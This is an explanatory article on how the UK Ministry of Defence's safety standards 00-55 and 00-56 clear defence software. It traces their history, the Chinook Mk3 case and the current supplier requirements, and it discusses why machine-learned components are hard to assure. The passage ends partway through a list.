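# UK Defence Standards 00-55 and 00-56 and the clearance of machine-learned software

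## Clearing defence software, and why learned software is different

Defence Standards 00-55 and 00-56 contain the safety requirements that the UK Ministry of Defence writes into its contracts with suppliers. 00-56 covers the safety of whole systems, such as a vehicle, an air traffic control facility or a satellite link that a company operates for the Ministry. 00-55 covers the software and programmable hardware in those systems, which the Ministry calls programmable elements. (Recent issues are numbered 00-055 and 00-056.) The first issues, in 1991, specified how suppliers had to develop their software. Suppliers now have to argue, with evidence, that what they deliver is safe for a stated use.

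Both standards were developed for software that people write line by line, but some newer software learns its behaviour from data. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, issued the notice *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) to everyone it oversees because such techniques were spreading into control systems and decision aids. Understanding why learned software is a problem for the standards requires knowing how ordinary software is cleared.

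### Who produces the evidence and who decides

Clearance is the responsible defence authority's decision that the armed forces may use a system within stated limits. The contractor does most of the work before that decision. Under the current 00-56, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the contractor identifies the hazards, keeps a running log of them, derives safety requirements to control them, and gathers evidence that the product meets each requirement. It then assembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

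The last words of that definition matter. Part 2 of the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the guidance volume, gives the example of a winch that the Ministry buys off the shelf. The manufacturer can list the winch's load limits and the ways it can jam, and warn about trapped hands. But whether the winch needs a guard depends on whether the crew will use it to launch a lifeboat or to pass stores between ships at sea, and the manufacturer may not know which.

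Auditors then examine the work. The contractor appoints one, who must be independent of the teams under audit. The Ministry normally appoints another, the independent safety auditor, from an outside organisation. This auditor can assess whether the contractor's safety plan was adequate, as well as whether the contractor followed it. For software in weapons and munitions, the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Code of Practice (DCOP) 109 Software and Programmable Hardware* (2026) adds an independent technical evaluation. Specialists in software safety check that the contractor has identified the programmable elements that contribute to a hazard, has developed them with a rigour that matches the hazard, and has evidence that it did so.

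An accountable person in the Ministry with the power to take safety decisions, not the contractor or the auditor, judges whether the system is safe enough. In military flying, this person is the Aviation Duty Holder or Accountable Manager. A contractor that knows how the forces will use its product may carry out the whole safety process up to, but not including, the acceptance of risk to life. According to ASEMS Online's *Safety Requirements and Contracts* (2022), guidance for the Ministry's acquisition teams, only the Ministry can set the level of risk it will tolerate for the military capability that a system brings.

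The standards give the Ministry argument and evidence on which a named person can base a decision, but they do not lead to a certificate. They bind a supplier because the Ministry has put them into a contract, often with clauses adapted to the job, and complying with them relieves nobody of their legal duties. Military aviation has a certification process, but the Military Aviation Authority runs it under its own regulations, with 00-55 and 00-56 among several assurance frameworks.

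### As low as reasonably practicable

The accountable person has to judge whether the risk to life is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Both ideas come from general British health and safety practice. The Health and Safety Executive's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for its work on major industrial hazards, places tolerable risks between the unacceptable and the broadly acceptable. People tolerate a risk in this zone in return for some benefit, provided that it is properly assessed, kept ALARP and reviewed periodically. The Ministry has to reduce any risk above the zone, whatever the cost.

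The legal test for ALARP comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The employer weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and must act unless that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A measure can therefore be reasonably practicable even when the sacrifice is greater than the benefit. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two deliberately easy examples. Spending £1 million to prevent five staff from bruising their knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

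Most decisions are made without such a calculation. HSE's inspectors compare an employer's precautions with established good practice, and following relevant good practice is usually enough. If a technology is too new to have established good practice, the employer follows whatever practice exists, considers what more it could do, and compares the risk with the sacrifice from first principles. An accountable person is likely to be in this position with learned software. The comparison also requires at least a rough estimate of the risk, which is hard to get for any software.

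### Why software is hard to clear

Mechanical parts wear out, so an engineer who runs enough switches for long enough can work out how often one will fail, and can add a spare to cover the failure. Software does not wear out. Its faults are systematic, because they are in the design from the start and cause the same failure every time a particular set of conditions arises. A second copy of the program does not protect against a fault, because it contains the same one. The Ministry of Defence explains in its code of practice that most such faults are introduced early, when somebody records a requirement badly or implements a design incorrectly.

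Testing catches some faults, but a test covers only the inputs and configuration the tester chose. A small routine that accepts two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a machine running a million tests a second would need more than half a million years to try them all. Real programs have far more possible inputs, and their behaviour also depends on what happened earlier.

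The usual answer is to control how people develop the software. For weapons and munitions, the Ministry of Defence calls a rigorous development process "the only viable method" of dealing with hazards that bugs create, and it wants more rigour where the consequences of failure are worse. Many standards define assurance levels, which are set by how bad a failure would be and determine which development and checking activities the developer must carry out. The international standard IEC 61508 has four levels, called safety integrity levels, and DO-178C, the civil standard for airborne software, has its own scale. The level comes from a hazard analysis of the whole system, so the same routine may need a high level in one product and a low one in another. The Ministry uses the general term "design integrity" for the rigour of development that substitutes for a probability of failure where nobody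 can calculate one.

This reasoning is indirect. The assessor infers from the care taken in making the program that few dangerous faults remain, but nobody has measured how often the finished program fails. The inference is reasonable for software written by programmers, because decades of experience have matched the activities to the mistakes programmers make. It is much less well supported for software produced in another way.

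### Rules and goals

Assurance levels are prescriptive because each level dictates which activities the supplier must carry out. A goal-based standard states what the supplier must show and leaves the supplier to choose and justify the methods. Penny, Eaton and colleagues (2001), in *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*, write one requirement both ways. The prescriptive version is "You shall install a 1 meter high rail at the edge of the cliff", and the goal-based version is "People shall be prevented from falling over the edge of the cliff". Under the second, a landowner may put up the rail, plant a thorn hedge or move the footpath, but has to convince somebody that the chosen measure works.

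Penny and colleagues, from the Civil Aviation Authority and the consultancy Adelard, preferred goals to lists for several reasons. If a supplier does everything on a list and an accident follows, whoever wrote the list gets the blame, although the supplier is legally responsible. Lists also record past experience, so they go out of date as engineering practice changes, and for a new kind of product they may be useless or even create dangers. In their view, the innovator is better placed than the regulator to make an innovation safe.

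The Ministry's own guidance, ASEMS Online, also lists advantages of prescriptive rules. They are easier to contract against, need no deep competence to apply, preserve lessons from earlier failures, and are harder to corrupt when a programme runs short of time or money. The last advantage is easy to underrate, because anyone can check whether a rail is a metre high, but people arguing that a hedge is adequate can become more optimistic as the deadline approaches.

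*Goals-based and rules-based approaches to regulation*, a study on the UK government's website, reports that pure versions of either approach are rare. Defence Standards 00-55 and 00-56 also mix the two. They require the supplier to meet objectives and make an argument, but the supplier normally does this by following an open standard (a published civil or foreign standard such as IEC 61508), including any assurance levels it contains.

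A grade can also apply to the evidence rather than the development work. Penny and colleagues described a scheme for air traffic software with five "assurance evidence levels", which set how deep and rigorous the argument and evidence must be for the regulator to believe a claim. They warned against confusing these with safety integrity levels, which are meant to help a developer choose suitable practices. In principle, a grade for evidence could apply to software that nobody wrote line by line, if someone can produce strong enough evidence.

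### How a learned component is made

A learned component is a piece of software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than being written out by a programmer. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a vehicle that has to recognise road signs through a camera. Engineers first collect images and label each one, typically by hand, with the correct answer. This gives them a training set of *n* pairs, (*x*₁, *y*₁) to (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ), where each *x* is an image and each *y* its label. They assume that some unknown function *f* connects the two, so that *y* = *f*(*x*), and look for a function *h* that approximates *f*.

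In modern systems *h* is commonly a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers called parameters. A loss function measures how far the answers from *h* are from the right ones, and training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce this loss on the training images. The aim is for *h* to work on images outside the training set as well, which is called generalisation. A single frame of high-definition video holds over six million values, so no training set comes close to covering what the camera may deliver.

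When training ends, engineers freeze the parameters and build the model into a larger program. Some of the surrounding code cleans up and shrinks each image before it reaches the model, some performs the model's arithmetic, and some uses the model's output to determine whether to brake. Programmers write this code in the ordinary way and can check it that way too, but they can't do either with the parameters.

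With written software, engineers break a requirement such as "stop at stop signs" into smaller ones until each can be implemented in a few lines of code. A reviewer can then trace from hazard to code and back. In 00-56 the Ministry of Defence treats this traceability as fundamental, since without it nobody can tell what the low-level checks contribute to the safety of the whole. In a trained network, tracing fails at the lower levels because no line of code corresponds to the requirement, and a reviewer who opens the file of parameters finds numbers with nothing to compare them against. In notes to 00-56, the Ministry accepts that tracing into a machine-learned implementation may be impossible, in which case the contractor has to supply an alternative argument. The Military Aviation Authority also identifies low-level requirements and their verification as the main differences from traditional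 software.

Requirements for learned software are often only partly stated. Engineers turn to machine learning largely because nobody can write down what makes a patch of pixels a stop sign in fog, in low sun or behind a branch. Paterson and colleagues describe representative data sets as replacing the detailed specification. If the data include no signs under snow, the specification has a gap that no document records. A human driver fills such gaps from general knowledge, but for a learned component somebody has to notice what the driver takes for granted and make it explicit.

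A wrong answer from written software usually points to a fault that a programmer can find and remove, but a learned component is expected to give some wrong answers. One of Paterson and colleagues' requirements is therefore that a stop sign be correctly detected in 95 per cent of the frames taken within 80 metres of it. Under 00-56, a contractor who observes unexpected behaviour has to work out whether it is part of the design or is counter-evidence, meaning evidence that the system may not meet its safety requirements. When the design allows one miss in twenty, the contractor cannot tell which it is from a single miss.

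### Fixed models and adaptive systems

A fixed model is a learned component whose parameters do not change after release. If it makes a mistake on an image, it will make the same mistake when given that image again, so its failures are as systematic as those of written software. They may look random on the road because no two images there are quite alike. An adaptive system keeps changing its behaviour in service, for instance in response to live feedback.

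The difference matters because evidence applies to a particular version of the software. Penny and colleagues set a separate objective that all evidence should come from a known executable version. 00-56 similarly requires the contractor to record the exact build of every item it delivers and to revisit the hazard analysis and the safety case after a change. When developers retrain a fixed model, they produce a new version that has to go through change control. An adaptive system may no longer behave in April as it did when it was tested in March.

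The Military Aviation Authority recommends that early uses of machine learning in aircraft keep to fixed models within a defined operating domain, the range of conditions in which the component may operate. It expects adaptive systems with safety functions to bring "significant certification challenges" until engineers better understand how to assure them. Paterson and colleagues likewise designed their method mainly for models that finish learning before they enter service. 00-55 includes an objective on the safety consequences of adaptive behaviour, so the Ministry has not ruled such systems out.

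### The question for the standards

Assurance-level schemes require developers to trace requirements into code and check the code against them. A learned component has no code that can be traced this way, and may not have a complete requirement either. The goal-based parts of 00-55 and 00-56 address this by letting a supplier propose other methods and argue for them. The reasons Penny and colleagues gave for using goals apply fairly strongly to learned software, for which past practice offers little guidance.

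But a goal only frees the supplier from having to use a particular method. The accountable person still needs grounds for believing that the component will behave acceptably in service, and being free to choose the argument doesn't make weak evidence stronger. Can an argued case replace the activities that are impossible with learned software well enough for somebody to clear the system, or does it only move the difficulty from the method to the evidence?

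## How the two standards moved from required methods to argued safety cases

Through the 1990s, the Ministry of Defence largely prescribed the methods that suppliers of safety-critical software had to use. In 2004 it stopped prescribing methods and instead asked suppliers to argue that their software was safe. Ten years later it steered them back towards published lists of activities, mostly civil ones. Machine-learned software did not prompt any of these changes, but the period between 2005 and 2014 is the closest there has been to a trial of clearing defence software by argument without an accepted list of methods.

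| Date | Issue | What the supplier had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 00-55 and 00-56, interim | Find the safety-critical parts by hazard analysis and develop their software with formal methods |
| 1996 | 00-56 Issue 2 | Analyse hazards and assign integrity levels |
| August 1997 | 00-55 Issue 2 | Use methods graded by integrity level and write a software safety case |
| December 2004 | 00-56 Interim Issue 3 | Argue, with evidence, that the system is safe |
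| April 2005 | 00-55 declared obsolete | Rely on 00-56 for software too |
| June 2007 | 00-56 Issue 4 | As in Interim Issue 3, with clearer wording |
| December 2014 | 00-55 Interim Issue 3 | Normally follow an open standard and fill any gaps |
| 2016 and 2021 | 00-55, later issues | As in 2014 |

### Prescribed methods, 1991

Geary, writing from inside the Ministry's naval procurement branch in *Safety Management* (1991), traces the standards to a 1986 report in which a government advisory council raised concerns about software in safety-critical uses. In 1989 the defence minister Tim Sainsbury told MPs that policy favoured existing international standards, but that none was adequate for safety-related software in defence equipment (Hansard, *HC Deb 28 April 1989 vol 151 cc683-4W*).

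The interim 00-55, dated 5 April 1991, required suppliers to write the specification of safety-critical software in a mathematical notation and argue mathematically that the design and code met it. Programmers also had to keep to a restricted style that avoided features such as recursion, where a routine calls itself, and memory claimed while the program runs, because these make it hard to predict what a program will do or whether it will run out of space. The guidance volume, the Ministry of Defence's *The Procurement of Safety Critical Software in Defence Equipment* (1991), had separate articles on the design team, the team that checked its work, and a safety assurance authority within the Ministry.

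The mathematical part of this is called formal methods. Much of it rests on an idea that the British computer scientist Tony Hoare published in 1969. In a common notation, {*P*} *S* {*Q*} means that if condition *P* holds before program *S* runs, and *S* finishes, then condition *Q* holds afterwards. Suppose that a control surface must never receive a command *c* outside the range from −20 to 20 degrees. *Q* is then −20 ≤ *c* ≤ 20. *P* can be empty, because the pilot may ask for any angle. *S* might be "if *c* > 20, set *c* to 20; otherwise, if *c* < −20, set *c* to −20". If *c* starts above 20, it ends at 20. If it starts below −20, it ends at −20. Otherwise it is already in range and *S* does not change it, so *Q* holds for every possible *c*. No practical amount of testing could prove such a result for a sizeable program.

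The proof does not show that 20 degrees was the right limit. Jones and Thomas (2020), in *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK*, consider formal methods essential for high-quality software, but concede that it is a huge challenge in itself to argue that a specification meets its users' needs. With a learned component, the difficulty comes earlier, because there is usually no *Q* that anybody can write down, as with the stop sign in fog.

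The Ministry needed 00-56 to identify which software was critical enough to justify the effort of applying 00-55. Geary found little to copy outside heavy construction, nuclear power and chemicals, and the Ministry based its first draft on the procedures of a large defence contractor. Under the draft, a supplier would analyse the hazards of the whole system from the top down, find the components that could contribute to them, and give each a safety classification. The supplier would then apply 00-55 only to the critical software. Geary also wanted this work done early, because project safety committees often started after the main design decisions, and correcting a flaw after production typically cost a hundred times as much as correcting it during specification and design.

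The Ministry revised the 1989 draft after trials on live projects. The draft's classification of components had been too simple. The revised version also allowed for systems that are dangerous when they stop. A civil system usually fails safe by shutting down or handing control to a person, but if a ship's close-in weapon shuts down during an attack, the ship and its crew may be lost. Assessors in the trials also found it hard to quote a fixed price for the whole job, partly because they had no experience of pricing the work and partly because the amount of work depended on the quality of the design contractor's documents.

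### The dispute over formal methods

The 1989 draft of 00-55 was controversial, mostly because it made formal methods integral. *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* (Tierney, 1991) traces both standards from their beginnings in the Ministry in the early 1980s and finds that 00-55 had become a forum for the hopes and fears of Britain's safety-critical software engineers. Sainsbury had told MPs in April 1989 that consultation would determine how far formal methods would be mandatory (Hansard). They were still integral to the interim standard of 1991.

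The testing requirements were also ambitious. In *Testing*, an article from the software company Praxis, Ould (1991) compared them with what was possible at the time and challenged the developers of methods and tools to close the gap.

IBM had been learning what a supplier would be taking on since the early 1980s, when it began working with Oxford University to specify parts of CICS in a notation called Z. CICS was its transaction-processing product, with well over half a million lines of code. Jones and Thomas reproduce a comparison from the project in which the engineers using Z found more of their problems early and had fewer overall. Yet when some of the participants met again in 2011, they found little trace of Z at IBM's Hursley laboratory. Engineers had needed courses even to read the specifications, and Jones noted that one fairly senior manager, when assured that Z was only mathematical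 notation, replied "I hate mathematics". There was also pressure for better tools and a standard version of the notation, and the supporters inside the company were too few and moved on.

The Sizewell B nuclear power station was a harder case because Westinghouse had already written about 100,000 lines of code for the reactor's protection system, without a formal specification, when the nuclear regulator decided that the software needed formal verification. From January 1989 to 1993, a British team that grew to more than 80 people translated the two English specifications into mathematics by hand and checked the code against them with a static analysis tool, which examines a program without running it. Jones and Thomas put the cost at £7 million, or about £70 a line. A review for the operator blamed much of the cost on the manual translation and recommended planning such checks during design.

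Neither project was for the Ministry, but together they suggest that both sides of the dispute were partly right. Formal methods could find faults that other methods missed or found late, if the supplier had trained people and used the methods from the start. Requiring formal methods for existing software could be extremely expensive.

### Integrity levels and a software safety case, 1997

Issue 2 of 00-55, the Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment*, replaced the 1991 interim standard on 1 August 1997. The interim standard applied only to software designated as safety-critical, whereas Issue 2 applied to all safety-related software in defence equipment, including much code for which full formal treatment would have been excessive.

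The Ministry of Defence dealt with this by grading the requirements. Each piece of software received one of four safety integrity levels, from S1 to S4, based on the hazard analysis under 00-56, which the Ministry had reissued in 1996. At S4, the most demanding level, a supplier had to use the full set of methods, including formal specification and proof. At lower levels, it could justify doing less.

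Issue 2 of 00-55 also required a safety case for the software itself, seven years before the Ministry stopped prescribing methods. Until then, the supplier had to argue mostly from evidence that the standard required, and an assessor knew roughly what a safety case for S4 software should contain.

### Argument in place of method, 2004 to 2007

*Evolution of the UK Defence Safety Standards* (McDermid) traces the calls for change to experience in industry and to Standards Breakthrough, a Ministry review of its standards. The result was Interim Issue 3 of 00-56, dated 17 December 2004 and released the following month. *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* (Hamilton, 2005) describes it as a move away from mandating specific processes. Suppliers now had to justify their systems with safety cases containing explicit arguments and compelling evidence.

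Hamilton preferred a goal-based standard mainly for its flexibility, especially for systems with off-the-shelf components. If the Ministry buys a radio that contains a commercial operating system, the operating system was finished years ago for other customers, and the radio's supplier cannot have its developers start again from a formal specification. The supplier could analyse the finished code, as the Sizewell team did, if the owner gave it access and somebody paid for the work. Under a goal-based standard, it can offer other evidence, such as a record of use elsewhere or a design in which a failure of the operating system does no harm. Hamilton also expected difficulties, because suppliers would have to learn to justify safety claims and the Ministry's buyers would have to learn to judge them. Producing a goal-based standard for software had also been a challenge.

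The Ministry declared 00-55 obsolete on 29 April 2005, so 00-56 had to cover software as well as whole systems. Issue 4 followed on 1 June 2007. It clarified the text and removed the word "interim", but changed little of substance.

In Issue 4, the Ministry of Defence required a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" argument, in proportion to the system's risk and complexity and the unfamiliarity of the circumstances. Risk here meant the risk without any mitigation, so a supplier could not reduce its burden of proof by citing safeguards it had yet to prove effective. A bidder had to say how it would meet each requirement and declare any intended deviation. The two sides could agree to drop a requirement only if doing so harmed neither the system's safety nor the evidence for it.

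Taken literally, these terms require a lot of evidence for a learned component, because it is complex and unfamiliar and, where it controls something dangerous, the risk without mitigation is also high. But "in proportion" means only that a supplier needs more evidence than it would for something simpler. The supplier had to propose how much more and what kind, and the Ministry had to judge the proposal.

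### The Chinook Mk3

The Chinook Mk3 procurement, which began under the older standards and ended under Issue 4, shows what can happen when the evidence is missing. In July 1995, the Ministry decided that eight of the 14 Chinook helicopters it was buying from Boeing should be the Mk3, an enhanced version for special forces with longer range, night vision sensors and better navigation. *Battlefield Helicopters* (2004), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, gives the planned cost as £259 million and planned entry into service as November 1998.

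The new displays would not fit in the existing cockpit. The Royal Netherlands Air Force flew Chinooks with a fully digital cockpit, but the programme could not afford one, so the Ministry settled for a hybrid of the old analogue instruments and new digital systems. By December 2001 it had accepted all eight aircraft, which met and in places exceeded the contract. None could enter service, because the flight displays depended on software and the contract had not required anyone to analyse the software's code and documentation to UK defence standards.

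The omission was deliberate. The displays were based on the Dutch ones, so the Ministry thought it could build an adequate safety case on similarity. But no other Chinook had this mixture of old and new instruments, and the Dutch experience did not apply to it. By 2004, one of the main avionics contractors had offered access to some software data. The National Audit Office warned that analysing it would be slow and expensive and might not succeed, because the old software did not suit the techniques used to confirm that a design was robust.

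The Ministry therefore cleared the helicopters to fly only above 500 feet, out of cloud, and where the pilot could fly by looking outside without relying on the displays. These restrictions allowed only limited flight trials. There was too little evidence that the software was safe, although nobody had shown it to be dangerous.

In June 2004 the Ministry of Defence chose a programme called Fix to Field to make its Chinook Mk3 helicopters airworthy for special operations, then spent years negotiating the price. According to the National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence Chinook Mk3 Helicopters*, published in June 2008, the Ministry cancelled Fix to Field in March 2007, when troops in Afghanistan were short of helicopters. It decided instead to convert the aircraft for ordinary transport work, a project it called Reversion, and placed the main contract that December. The auditors put the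 total cost at about £422 million. They found that the decision had lacked the analysis they would expect for an investment of that size, although it would make the helicopters available two years earlier than Fix to Field. The first converted aircraft entered RAF service about eight years after Boeing had delivered them. At the ceremony, the Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, said "This has not been our finest hour", according to Shephard Media's *Mk3 Chinook joins the ranks, finally*.

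FlightGlobal reported that the reversion made the helicopters similar to the Mk2 Chinooks the RAF already flew. In effect, the Ministry dealt with the missing evidence by changing the helicopters into a version it knew how to clear.

In the Public Accounts Committee's *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (2009), MPs blamed the contract, and the chairman, Edward Leigh, described buying the aircraft without securing access to the source code as an "appalling decision". The committee also pointed out that grounding the Mk3s had exposed troops to other risks. They had made more of their dangerous journeys by road, and special forces had flown older Chinooks with a bolt-on night-flying package that compounded the safety risks.

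The Ministry only partly accepted the finding on source code. In its reply, published in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes on the Fourth to the Sixth* (2009), it promised not to place a contract until it had either a way to access essential code or a suitable alternative process for assuring safety. It also said it would take account of other nations' safety records in future, but that the safety case would have to address any differences in environment and use.

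A supplier could therefore still argue that software was safe even if nobody in the Ministry had seen its code. The Mk3 case suggests that such an argument has to rest on evidence about the exact configuration being delivered, which the Dutch comparison could not provide. It also suggests that access to the code may not be enough, since the analysts might have been unable to analyse the legacy software even with the files. A buyer of a learned component could have the same difficulty from the start, even if it owns every parameter.

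### York's attempt to say how much is enough

By 2009 the Ministry also had the more general problem that buyers and suppliers lacked clear guidance on how to evaluate software under Issue 4, as Menon, Hawkins and colleagues reported in *An Overview of the SoBP for Software in the Context of DS*. Their example was the Chinook Mk3, whose project team had struggled to determine the safety of both the engine control and the cockpit display software. In its reply to the MPs, the Ministry promised to publish guidance by the end of June 2009. It had given the work to the Software Systems Engineering Initiative, a group at the University of York, which completed the first issue of its Standard of Best Practice that August.

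Under the York guidance, a software safety argument has to show that the safety requirements are complete and accurate for the hazards, that the software satisfies them, that the requirements can be traced up to the hazards and down through the design to the code, and that the software and its development are sound enough for the evidence to be trusted. That soundness includes freedom from basic errors such as division by zero. The supplier also has to search for counter-evidence and assess its effect on the argument.

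Some uncertainty always remains, and Menon and colleagues call it an assurance deficit, meaning missing information that reduces justified confidence in a claim. A supplier may leave a deficit in place if the cost of removing it would be out of proportion to the benefit. This resembles the ALARP test, but applies to gaps in knowledge instead of risk. Suppose a supplier has tested a routine thoroughly on a simulator but not on the aircraft's processor. If testing on that processor would take a week and might reveal timing faults, the deficit is hard to justify. The supplier may be able to defend the deficit if the only way to learn more is to build a second aircraft.

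Managers review the argument repeatedly during development. They can let the work proceed, ask for further safety work, send the supplier back to repeat a step, or move the project into a "containment" phase. A project enters containment when it has a deficit that nobody can justify and the original plan offers no way to reduce it. People from all sides then look for other ways to resolve the deficit, and if they find none, the managers can end the development. The managers must judge the argument acceptable before a project can reach acceptance.

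York gave no explicit instructions on how to develop software, because that would have gone against the goal-based approach. Its guidance is therefore much better on the order in which to ask questions than on what counts as a sufficient answer. For that, it refers managers to safety experts and to arguments and evidence from similar projects. A manager can probably find these for a flight display, but the first team to submit a learned component has no earlier case to compare with, and it can't complete the downward half of the tracing. The test for deficits is also hard to apply, because weighing the benefit of closing a gap requires an estimate of what the gap might conceal, and with learned software often nobody knows.

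### The return of 00-55, 2014

Jolliffe (2014), in *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55*, recalled that people had expected 00-56 to explain how to develop and buy safety-related software once 00-55 had gone, but that this had "proved elusive despite a number of attempts". The obsolete 00-55 remained one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards. Jolliffe wrote that it was reissued because of this continuing demand and because the Ministry needed clarity and consistency when buying software.

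The downloads are weak evidence that the old methods were right, but they suggest that engineers wanted definite guidance, even from a text the Ministry had withdrawn. Complaints about projects may have added to the pressure. In *Interim Def Stan 00-55 Issue 3*, an announcement of a seminar on the new standard, Parsons (2014) remarked that people often blamed software for failures in large government and industry projects.

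The Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2014), published that December as Interim Issue 3 of 00-55, made the preferred route an open standard "with proven pedigree" and did not bring back the methods of 1991. The supplier proposed the open standard and had to justify the choice. The new 00-55 covered programmable hardware as well as software, and off-the-shelf products as well as new ones. If the supplier's analysis showed that a programmable element could not credibly contribute to a hazard or weaken a safeguard, and the Ministry agreed, the supplier had nothing further to do under 00-55.

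The policy behind this was almost the one Sainsbury had described in 1989, to use civil standards where possible and military ones only as necessary. In 1989 the Ministry had found no adequate civil standard. Since then, the international committee whose early work Sainsbury mentioned had produced IEC 61508, and aviation had DO-178 for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware. DE&S's *Defence Standards 00-56, 00-55 and 00-27* (2015), a bulletin from the Ministry's procurement organisation, lists all three as examples in the new guidance. According to the bulletin, Issue 6 of 00-56 kept its goal-based approach, so the Ministry still relied on argument for the system as a whole.

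A civil standard may not produce all the evidence that the forces need, and the Ministry calls the shortfall the military delta. For example, evidence that is adequate for an airliner's map display may not be adequate if a helicopter crew will rely on the same display at low level on a dark night. The supplier has to close this gap by adding to the civil standard or borrowing suitable practices from another standard. The 1991 standard dealt with the same difficulty for the ship's gun, but it was the Ministry's own standard rather than a civil one.

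The Military Aviation Authority (2015) proposed replacing 00-56 Issue 4 with the revived 00-55 as the requirement for safety-related software in its design requirements for aircraft. One attraction was that 00-55 now dealt with security weaknesses that could affect safety, which the civil aviation standards did not explicitly cover.

The Ministry kept the preference for open standards when it reissued 00-55 in April 2016 and July 2021. For hand-written software, this preference settles much of what Issue 4 of 00-56 had left open, because both sides can look up in an accepted standard which checks to expect at each level. Where those checks don't apply to a learned component, its supplier has to propose other evidence and persuade the Ministry that it is enough, much as every software supplier had to do between 2005 and 2014.

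## What the standards require of a software supplier today

The current 00-56 dates from October 2023, with the requirements at Issue 8 and the guidance at Issue 6. The current 00-55 is Issue 5, from July 2021. *Software and Programmable Hardware* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2026), the DCOP 109 code of practice for weapons and munitions, lists the objectives that 00-55 sets for all defence software and describes the evidence that shows a supplier has met them.

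A supplier's work under these standards begins before it has a contract. Suppose a company is bidding to supply a driverless truck to carry stores around military bases. A fixed machine-learned model detects people in the camera images, and conventional software applies the brakes when the model detects someone. The main hazard is that the model fails to detect a person.

### The bid

When the Ministry of Defence invites bids, it tells bidders which parts of 00-56 it intends to apply. Each bidder replies with a compliance matrix, a table that shows, for each clause of the standard, whether the bidder offers to comply in full, in part or by an alternative means, or requests a waiver. The bidder must also explain why any alternative is acceptable. Bidders may propose changes to the requirements, but only the Ministry can make them. The Ministry warns in its guidance that a detailed and unambiguous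 matrix may help to decide who wins.

In Issue 8, the Ministry of Defence replaced every "should" in the requirements with "shall" to avoid commercial ambiguity. A bidder that can't meet a requirement therefore has to negotiate an exemption, whereas before it might have treated it as advice.

The Ministry's template for the matrix marks some clauses as mandatory and others as open to tailoring. Suppliers need a robust reason to depart from a mandatory clause. One such clause requires them to trace each safety requirement to its source, which is usually a hazard. The truck's supplier can do this, because "detect anyone within 20 metres" follows directly from the hazard of running somebody over. The clauses open to tailoring include those on supplying diverse evidence and justifying the methods used. These probably matter more for a learned component than for ordinary software, yet they are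 easier to negotiate away. The safeguard in Issue 4 against dropping requirements that matter to safety still applies.

Bidders normally submit a draft safety management plan. It sets out what safety work the supplier will do, who will do it, when, and with which methods and tools. The two sides must agree the plan before any of that work starts. The plan must also cover subcontractors, which for the truck would include a firm that labels the training images.

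The people doing the work have to be competent, but the Ministry accepts that formal training in a new technology may not exist yet. In that case, a supplier may rely more on skills from related technologies and bring in outside advice. The Ministry can also ask for a draft safety case report if an outline of the argument would help it choose between bids. Asking for one would be sensible for the truck, because two bidders could offer similar detectors with very different plans for showing that they work.

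### Choosing an open standard

The supplier also proposes an open standard, and 00-55 contains instructions for adopting three. The UK Ministry of Defence lists them in order of preference:

1. IEC 61508, in its 2010 edition
2. DO-178B or DO-178C, for airborne software, used with the aircraft development guidelines ARP4754
3. DO-254, for airborne electronic hardware, also used with ARP4754

A supplier that follows these instructions doesn't need to have its choice evaluated again, because the committee responsible for 00-55 has already assessed the three standards. If a weapons supplier proposes anything else, independent specialists should assess the proposal against the adoption criteria in 00-55. The easiest option is therefore to use standards whose checks suit written code much better than trained parameters.

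Under 00-55, a supplier may also propose and justify practices other than an established open standard. The Ministry of Defence wants 00-55 to apply to every current and emerging technology but admits that it is unlikely ever to do so fully. For a technology the standard does not cover, the supplier must propose a mitigation strategy based on the "sensible application" of the assurance requirements. The project's safety committee, made up of people with a stake in the project's safety, must agree to the strategy.

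A note in 00-56 also says that suppliers of new technology may have to use emerging standards from another field, even if those standards don't meet all of the Ministry's requirements. An aircraft company could therefore use a car industry standard for machine learning, but the guidance calls for a more robust justification when a standard is used outside its usual field.

According to the code of practice, the two requirements suppliers most often overlook are to agree the open standard and to agree the extent and depth of the safety evidence before signing a contract. When they don't agree the safety evidence in advance, as happened with the Chinook Mk3, it is likely to be poor or missing.

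For the truck, the open standard would leave the two sides to agree on more of the evidence themselves. They would need to settle how many test images to collect, in what weather and light, what rate of missed people is acceptable, and who keeps the data. If they leave this until after the contract is signed, the supplier could reasonably charge extra for each request for more testing.

### Filling the military delta

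The supplier next compares its chosen standard with 00-56 to find the military delta, in which the Ministry of Defence includes three kinds of mismatch. A civil standard may omit something the Ministry needs, such as an independent safety audit. It may demand a safety feature that would interfere with military operations. It may also require work that is unnecessary because the forces use the equipment in only a limited way.

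IEC 61508 doesn't explicitly require a safety case, so the supplier has to build one from the material its activities produce. The supplier also has to add a hazard log in the form the Ministry wants and a command summary, which gives the commanding officer the system's limits and main risks. The American military standard MIL-STD-882E doesn't set requirements for a system's design integrity, so a supplier using it has to propose its own scheme.

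Some deltas affect the design itself, such as one described in the Military Aviation Authority's *Review and amendment of Part 13 Sections 1.7 and 1.8* (2015), a change to its design requirements for aircraft. Designers of civil aircraft arrange their systems so that the failure of one critical software function should not destroy the aircraft. The same software may lack that protection in a military aircraft. The designer then has to add independent safeguards or, if that is impossible, use a higher assurance level or extra assurance methods.

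The Ministry names artificial intelligence, along with cyber security and data safety, as an area where open standards may fall short. It suggests four ways to make up a shortfall:

- use a higher assurance level from the same standard
- test and analyse the software more thoroughly
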